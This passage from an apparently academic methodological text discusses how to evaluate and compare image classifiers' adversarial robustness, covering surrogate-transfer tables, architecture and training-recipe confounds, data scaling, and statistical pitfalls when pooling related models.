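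The surrogate's architecture also affects how the targets rank. Among the eight adversarially trained targets of Awad and colleagues, ViT-Base/16 had the highest accuracy under each of the three adversarially trained CNN surrogates, between 16.80% and 21.50%. Under the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny/16, it had the lowest, 6.90%, while the other seven kept at least 15%. A standard-trained surrogate can also be stronger than an adversarially trained one when it is closely related to the target. The standard-trained DenseNet121 lowered the accuracy of the standard-trained DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while the adversarially trained DenseNet121 lowered it only to 11.95%.

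The study added preprocessing layers that equalise pixel scaling, but the paper doesn't give the input size for the standard-trained targets. All the adversarial training used 224-pixel images. EfficientNetB7, one of the standard-trained targets, has a clean accuracy of 76.20%, although its developers reported about 84% at its native 600 pixels. The sampling margin with 2,000 images is only about ±2 points, which is too small to explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the network received smaller images than it was built for. If so, its transfer accuracy doesn't describe the model as people normally use it.

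### Errors between similar classes

Some ImageNet classes are so similar that mistaking one for another hardly looks like a successful attack. ImageNet has 130 classes for dogs and related animals, and separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong classes the target models predicted. They took 19,025 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly and attacked them with C&W and with PGD at 38/255, a very large budget chosen to produce many adversarial images that transfer.

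When an adversarial image fooled a target model, the model put it in one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the original image 71.1% of the time. For images of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% of errors stayed within those 130 classes, compared with the 13% expected if errors were spread evenly over all other classes. For bird images, 71.4% of errors stayed within the 59 bird classes.

A target model that barely distinguishes two terrier breeds can misclassify many images under a perturbation that does little more than add noise. This affects a ranking if some targets separate similar classes better than others. It helps to report a second score that counts only errors outside the original group of classes, such as a dog classified as a vehicle. The ordinary score should stay in the table, because confusing similar classes can still do harm, for instance when a classifier must tell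 edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

### Building a surrogate-by-target table

The following numbers are invented. They show the accuracy of three targets on adversarial images from three surrogates, all at the same budget.

| Target (invented data) | CNN surrogate | Transformer surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a CNN | 30% | 62% | 45% |
| Q, a transformer | 60% | 28% | 50% |
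| R, adversarially trained | 58% | 60% | 25% |

The targets rank Q, R, P with the CNN surrogate; P, R, Q with the transformer; and Q, P, R with the adversarially trained one. Each target ranks last when the surrogate resembles it. If a white-box attack left P with 1%, Q with 2% and R with 22%, R would be by far the most robust, even though its average in the table is only about two points above the others and its lowest score is lower than that of P or Q.

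Averaging over surrogates doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on the choice of surrogates. Adding two more CNN surrogates with the same results would lower P's average from 45.7% to 39.4% and raise the other two averages above 51%. A comparison should therefore include the whole table and never a ranking from a single surrogate.

The surrogates should differ in training as well as architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture, but when each was the surrogate for one of the attacks in TA-Bench, the average accuracy of the target models was 35.93%, 18.61% and 24.70%, respectively. A reasonable minimum is a CNN, a transformer and an adversarially trained network, preferably from different developers. If a surrogate is also a target, its cell in the results table is a white-box result and should be excluded from the averages. Cells for closely related models,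 such as two DenseNets, should also be marked.

All targets should start from the same saved image, uncropped and at least as large as the largest input size among the models. The surrogate's wrapper resizes this image during the attack, and each target then applies its native preprocessing once. The researcher also has to run the unattacked versions of these files through every target, since saving and resizing can change the clean accuracy.

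Rounding to 8 bits can weaken the saved images, and *DMS* (2024) found that this loss was substantial. Using the same lossless files for every target doesn't prevent the loss, but it keeps saving from introducing differences between models. A control set with random changes of the same size takes little work to add and shows how much accuracy a target would lose to noise alone.

Testing every model on the same adversarial images is useful when the threat is an attacker who has only public models. It can also expose a failed white-box attack. If a model's accuracy is lower on the transferred images than on images made with its own gradients, from the same photographs and at the same budget, then the white-box attack has missed adversarial images that exist. Both runs must use the same input size and crop so that the two attacks search the same set of permitted images.

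## Drawing conclusions about architecture, data and training

A table of 300 models does not show why some are more robust than others, even if every score is correct. Each model's developers chose its architecture, training data, training recipe and input size, and they usually changed several of these at once.

Even models from a single laboratory can differ in more than architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four adversarially trained networks from Liu and colleagues' collection. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the transformer ViT-B/16 has 49.7% accuracy and the CNN ResNet-101 has 42.2%. This 7.5-point gap can't be attributed to architecture alone, because ViT-B/16 also has almost twice as many weights and was trained differently. It trained for 300 epochs with stronger data augmentation (random distortion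 and mixing of the training images) and the AdamW optimiser, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with SGD, an older optimiser.

Input size can change along with network size. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, found that larger networks are more robust in most families, but larger EfficientNets are less robust under ℓ∞ attacks. They suspect this is because the input size grows, from 224 pixels in the smallest EfficientNet to 240 and 260 in the next two.

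Many models also share ancestors, because developers release one design in several sizes or fine-tune a network that someone else published. Related models tend to have similar scores, so N of them carry less information than N independent ones. For families of m models, a rough formula for the effective number when testing a correlation between two scores is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strongly members of the same family resemble each other on each score. For 326 models in families of ten, with both values at 0.7, N_eff is about 60. The smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level then rises from 0.11 to 0.25.

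### Accuracy and robustness

Su and colleagues concluded in 2018 that more accurate networks are less robust. For each of their 18 networks, they measured how large a perturbation it takes to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, using only images that it classified correctly. The ℓ∞ distances found by iterative FGSM followed the line

distance = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062.

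On pixels from 0 to 1, this gives 9.6 brightness steps for AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, and 2.8 steps for NASNet, with 82.7%.

The fitted line uses only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier. A network is on this frontier if no other network beats it on both accuracy and robustness. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises along such a frontier, so this selection ruled out a positive slope. It did not determine the logarithmic shape, which is a finding. One network off the frontier, a small MobileNet, has only 59.1% accuracy and is also among the most vulnerable.

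Accuracy on the frontier also rises with release year, from AlexNet in 2012 to NASNet in 2017, so we can't use these six networks to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of other changes over those five years. For example, AlexNet and the two VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers, while the three newer networks have more complicated connections. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks needed slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations. The deeper networks are also mostly more accurate, so robustness tends to rise with accuracy within these families, which is the opposite of the trade-off on the frontier.

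Later studies with larger model zoos found that more accurate models tend to be more robust. Linsley and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and ℓ2 tolerance, and Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation across 326 models. Unlike Su's zoo, theirs include transformers and adversarially trained networks.

The studies also use different measures. Su and colleagues measured the distance to a chosen wrong class, Linsley and colleagues the distance to any wrong class, and Hesse and colleagues the share of correct predictions that remain correct at 8/255. Su and colleagues also divided their ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels, although an ℓ2 distance grows only with the square root of that number. This penalises networks with large inputs, such as NASNet, whose inputs are 331 pixels a side. On this measure, their fitted line gives AlexNet roughly seven times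 NASNet's score. Dividing by the square root instead lowers the ratio to just under five, so the trade-off is smaller but still present.

Hesse and colleagues' matched groups are more informative than these correlations because they compare versions of the same or similar networks. In the table, ImageNet-1k is the usual version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-21k is a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, and in this comparison only their final layer was trained on ImageNet's labels.

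| Change | Comparisons | Accuracy | FGSM and PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Transformers: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| Standard → self-supervised, new final layer | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10 |

Accuracy and robustness can rise together, fall together or move in opposite directions, depending on what the developers changed. The gain for CNNs is not significant, and the drop for transformers is significant only at the 20% level, though it is proportionally larger under AutoAttack (0.09 to 0.05). But adversarial training clearly lowers accuracy, even though the correlation across the whole zoo is positive. Developers therefore can't use that correlation to predict how a particular change that makes a network more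 accurate will affect its robustness.

### Adversarial and corruption robustness

Liu and colleagues reported that networks with higher adversarial robustness also cope better with common corruptions. Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis on similar models from their own zoo and found a correlation of 0.65, but across all 326 models they found no significant correlation (p = 0.84). With that many models, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01 in either direction. For images from other domains, such as sketches, the correlation was 0.69 in the smaller set and not significant in the full one (p = 0.15).

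In the full zoo, adversarial and corruption robustness correlate positively among transformers and negatively among CNNs, though only in CNNs trained on ImageNet-1k. The following invented zoo of eight models shows how pooling the models can hide these opposite correlations.

| Invented data | Adversarial scores | Corruption scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four CNNs | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 65, 60, 55, 50 |
| Four transformers | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 55, 60, 65 |

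The correlation between adversarial and corruption test scores is −1 among the CNNs, +1 among the transformers and exactly 0 among all eight models. If the set contained two copies of each transformer, the pooled correlation would be 0.33. If instead every transformer scored 20 points higher on the adversarial test and 15 points higher on the corruption test, it would be 0.53. Neither change would affect the correlation within either family.

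The general rule splits the covariance, the numerator of a correlation, into two parts. If w_f is the share of models in family f, and A and C are the two scores, then

Cov(A, C) = Σ w_f · Cov_f(A, C) + Σ w_f · (Ā_f − Ā)(C̄_f − C̄).

The first sum averages the covariances within families, and the second comes from differences between family averages. In the example with the higher-scoring transformers, the first sum is 0 and the second is 75, so the pooled correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two family averages. In a real model zoo, each family's share of the models depends on what people happened to upload.

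The negative correlation among CNNs may come from the networks trained with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes. These networks, up to 57 in all, score high under FGSM and PGD but very low on corrupted images. If most of them are CNNs trained on ImageNet-1k, as seems likely, they would pull the correlation down in the group where Hesse and colleagues found it negative. Switching to AutoAttack lowers their adversarial scores but might not remove this effect, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the scores and these networks still average slightly higher than their standard counterparts. Recalculating the correlation without them would test this explanation and requires no new attacks.

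There is also evidence that the two architectures respond differently to adversarial training. Tang and colleagues trained networks with and without it and found that it lowered corruption robustness in CNNs but slightly raised it in transformers. The CNNs' loss is partly due to lower clean accuracy, which fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues measure corruption robustness relative to clean accuracy, and in their 11 matched comparisons adversarial training changed it from 0.66 to 0.62, which is not a significant difference. So even in a collection where adversarial and corruption robustness correlate at 0.65, one can't expect adversarial training to protect a network against corruptions such as blur.

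### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons often found transformers more robust than CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies had compared ViT-B, which has about 86 million weights, with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million, and that the two had been trained differently. They instead compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, with ResNet-50 and trained both for 100 epochs, which gave clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%.

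Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both fell to 0%. The table shows the results with adversarial training at 4/255. ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which a network applies to its units' outputs. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and GELU is a smooth alternative that transformers usually use.

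| Network | Activation | Recipe | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | CNN | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | CNN | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | Transformer | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | CNN | 59.9% | 31.9% | Not reported |

The transformer, DeiT-S, leads ResNet-50 by eight points under PGD when each network uses its usual activation and training recipe. Giving ResNet-50 the smooth activation closes the gap. Training DeiT-S with the CNN recipe also closes it, but by making DeiT-S less robust. Bai and colleagues could not complete the comparison by training ResNet-50 with the full transformer recipe, because adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation.

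They credit the result to CNNs adopting the transformers' training recipes. The experiment shows that a network can be as robust as the transformer without self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of an image. It does not show that architecture is unimportant, because the activation function is part of the architecture.

Training accounted for the accuracy gap between two models in another of their tests, in which the attacker pastes textured patches over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Adding CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

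### Aligned recipes can favour one side

Tang and colleagues extended this approach to 49 architectures. They trained all of them for 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and basic augmentation, but used SGD for the CNNs and AdamW for the transformers, which often fail to train with SGD. Transformers were more robust under attack, while CNNs did better on corrupted images. The ranking also depended on the attack method and perturbation size. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM, and DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

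Aligning the training recipes did not affect all networks equally. ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of 66.7% with the shared recipe and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. With the shared recipe, its corruption score was 30.0, far below ResNet-50's 41.4, but with its own recipe it scored 41.5, which eliminated the CNN's advantage. Under the smallest attacks, however, ViT-B/16 scored higher with the shared recipe (22.3) than with its own (18.7).

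Singh and colleagues varied architecture and training recipe in the same experiment. They adversarially trained networks of similar size at 4/255, with first layers that either cut the image into separate patches or use overlapping convolutions. The basic recipe starts from random weights and runs for 50 epochs. The full recipe starts from a network trained on ordinary images, adds heavy augmentation and runs for 300 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

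| Network | First layers | Basic recipe | Full recipe | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 37.1% | 48.6% | 11.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutions | 37.6% | 49.5% | 11.9 |
| ViT-S | Patches | 31.8% | 44.0% | 12.2 |
| ViT-S | Convolutions | 34.4% | 48.1% | 13.7 |

With patch-based first layers and the basic training recipe, ConvNeXt leads ViT by 5.3 points, less than half of what either model gains from the better recipe. With convolutional first layers and the full recipe, the lead is 1.4 points. If one laboratory had published the best ViT and another the most basic ConvNeXt, ViT would appear 11 points ahead in a model zoo containing both.

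The first layers matter more for ViT than for ConvNeXt, but the comparison under the full recipe does not fully isolate their effect. No pretrained versions with convolutional first layers existed, so Singh and colleagues took the patch versions' weights, replaced the first layers and trained for another 100 epochs on ordinary images. This extra training could account for part of ViT's 4.1-point gain under the full recipe. The gain is 2.6 points under the basic recipe, which does not have this difference in training.

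The effect of a training recipe also depends on the architecture. Singh and colleagues found that adding heavy augmentation to pretrained networks with patch-based first layers raised ConvNeXt's robust accuracy by 4.9 points and ViT's by 0.1, so a shared recipe with heavy augmentation favours ConvNeXt. The ranking also depends on the attack's norm. With convolutional first layers and the full recipe, ConvNeXt is more robust under ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT is more robust under ℓ2 attacks, by 50.4% to 48.4%.

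### Comparing the best available versions

Pinto and colleagues reject aligned training in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They point out that DeiT performs much worse without its usual training techniques, so an aligned comparison is of limited use to someone looking for the best network. They kept the published recipes and found no clear winner in calibration, detection of unfamiliar images or robustness to changes in the type of image. They did not run gradient attacks, so their result neither confirms nor refutes Bai's.

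*RobustART* and *An Impartial Take* disagree partly because they address different questions. *RobustART* comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture, while *An Impartial Take* comes closer to helping an engineer choose a network, so their different conclusions can both be correct.

Hesse and colleagues tried to improve the comparison of downloaded models by selecting 46 CNNs and 46 transformers with similar training and sizes, leaving out CNNs from before 2020. Average accuracy was 0.81 in both groups, and the adversarial scores were 0.11 for CNNs and 0.20 for transformers. They conclude that transformers are better on almost every quality but urge caution, and the difference in adversarial robustness is not significant even at the 20% level. Their table of AutoAttack results lists the same two adversarial scores for this comparison. This looks like a copying error, because scores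 fell sharply under AutoAttack in nearly every other group without adversarial training. If so, the comparison has no valid results under a stronger attack.

Studies of corrupted and unfamiliar images have also reached different conclusions. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S kept an advantage of 9 to 10 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, which they attributed to its architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) then showed that CNNs can match or beat transformers on such tests after adopting some transformer design elements. When models combine elements from both families, the labels "CNN" and "transformer" are no longer useful for explaining differences in robustness.

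### Training data and pretraining

Developers tend to train larger networks on larger datasets, so it is hard to separate the effects of model size and data by comparing pretrained models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. But data and model size correlate at 0.59, and the researchers warn that the 3.2-point figure is not adjusted for this correlation.

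The size of the error depends on how much larger the models with more data are. Suppose that models trained on ten times as many images have 1.5 times as many weights on average. If the slope for model size is accurate, size alone would lower the success rate by 13.4 · log₁₀(1.5) = 2.4 points, leaving less than one point attributable to the data. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fit a law that treats model size and data quantity separately. Data quality also varies between the models. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, trained on a curated dataset and slightly outperformed models that had about 155 times as many images.

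These attacks include coloured masks, pasted objects, ordinary corruptions and style changes. They use no gradients and have no fixed budget, so the results do not contradict studies in which more data failed to help against PGD. Tang and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's corruption score from 29.9 to 50.2 but lowered worst-case adversarial robustness in CNNs and transformers. Singh and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave no additional benefit when it was followed by adversarial training.

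*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) controls the last stage of training by adversarially fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks, each with 5 to 90 million weights, on six small datasets. With two losses and three fine-tuning methods, this gives 1,440 configurations. CNNs with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, whereas transformers appeared to have an advantage in Hesse and colleagues' zoo. The networks were tested on clean images, common corruptions and attacks under three norms, so a network can do well overall without being the best under ℓ∞ attacks. The study does not control pretraining, because the 40 networks come from different developers, and its results may not apply to larger networks or to training on the whole of ImageNet.

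This study also avoids the dispute over aligned recipes by tuning the settings for each configuration instead of imposing one set on all. Tuning every configuration with equal effort can be fairer than using identical settings, at least if the range of settings suits every architecture. But it takes far more compute, and adversarial fine-tuning with ten attack steps already takes about ten times as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

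### Matching and grouping downloaded models

A researcher who cannot retrain models can still compare matched pairs. Matching removes many differences between models but leaves few to compare, and those few may be closely related. Six of Hesse and colleagues' 11 comparisons for adversarial training involve a ConvNeXt, and the 11 adversarially trained networks come from three research groups. In their comparison with self-supervised networks that have a new final layer, the 13 supervised entries include only seven distinct networks, because ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S appear four times each. Repeating them keeps the averages balanced, but a t-test that treats the 13 entries as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

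Networks matched on the number of weights can still differ in other respects, such as computation. ViT-L/32 has about 307 million weights and ViT-L/16 about 305 million, but Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image because it splits the image into smaller patches.

When there are too few pairs, one can calculate the relation within each family and report it beside the pooled result. The common shortcut of subtracting each family's average from its scores removes only the differences between averages. In the invented zoo, the correlation would still be 0 because the opposite slopes cancel, so the analysis has to let the slopes differ between families. A within-family analysis needs enough models in each family that vary in the property of interest, and it can't measure the effect of something that all members share. The researcher should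 also define the families before looking at the scores, because with enough possible groupings one can almost always find one that gives whichever sign one is looking for.

Another remedy is to leave out related models. Reznik and colleagues used four robust classifiers to generate 1,008 images on which pairs of them disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They then tested other models from RobustBench on the same images. They excluded seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models because two were among the four classifiers, two were smaller versions of these, and three were built on their weights.

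The exclusions matter because the images were designed to expose weaknesses of the four classifiers, and closely related models could share those weaknesses. Each of the four agreed with people only about half the time, the rate expected by chance, on images generated to make it disagree with another model. The 17 remaining models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

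This rule makes the 17 models independent of the four classifiers but not of one another, and it depends on developers documenting which weights they started from. A study of correlations across the 17 would need a stricter rule, such as one model per architecture and research group, which would leave fewer models.

A bootstrap that draws whole model families instead of images uses every model and still accounts for the similarity within families. With dozens of families, it gives a reasonable margin of error for the correlation. But Su's 18 networks belong to only seven families, and AlexNet and NASNet, at the two ends of the frontier, are each the only member of their family. About a third of the draws would leave out AlexNet, and about a third would leave out NASNet, so the margin of error would be wide and unreliable.
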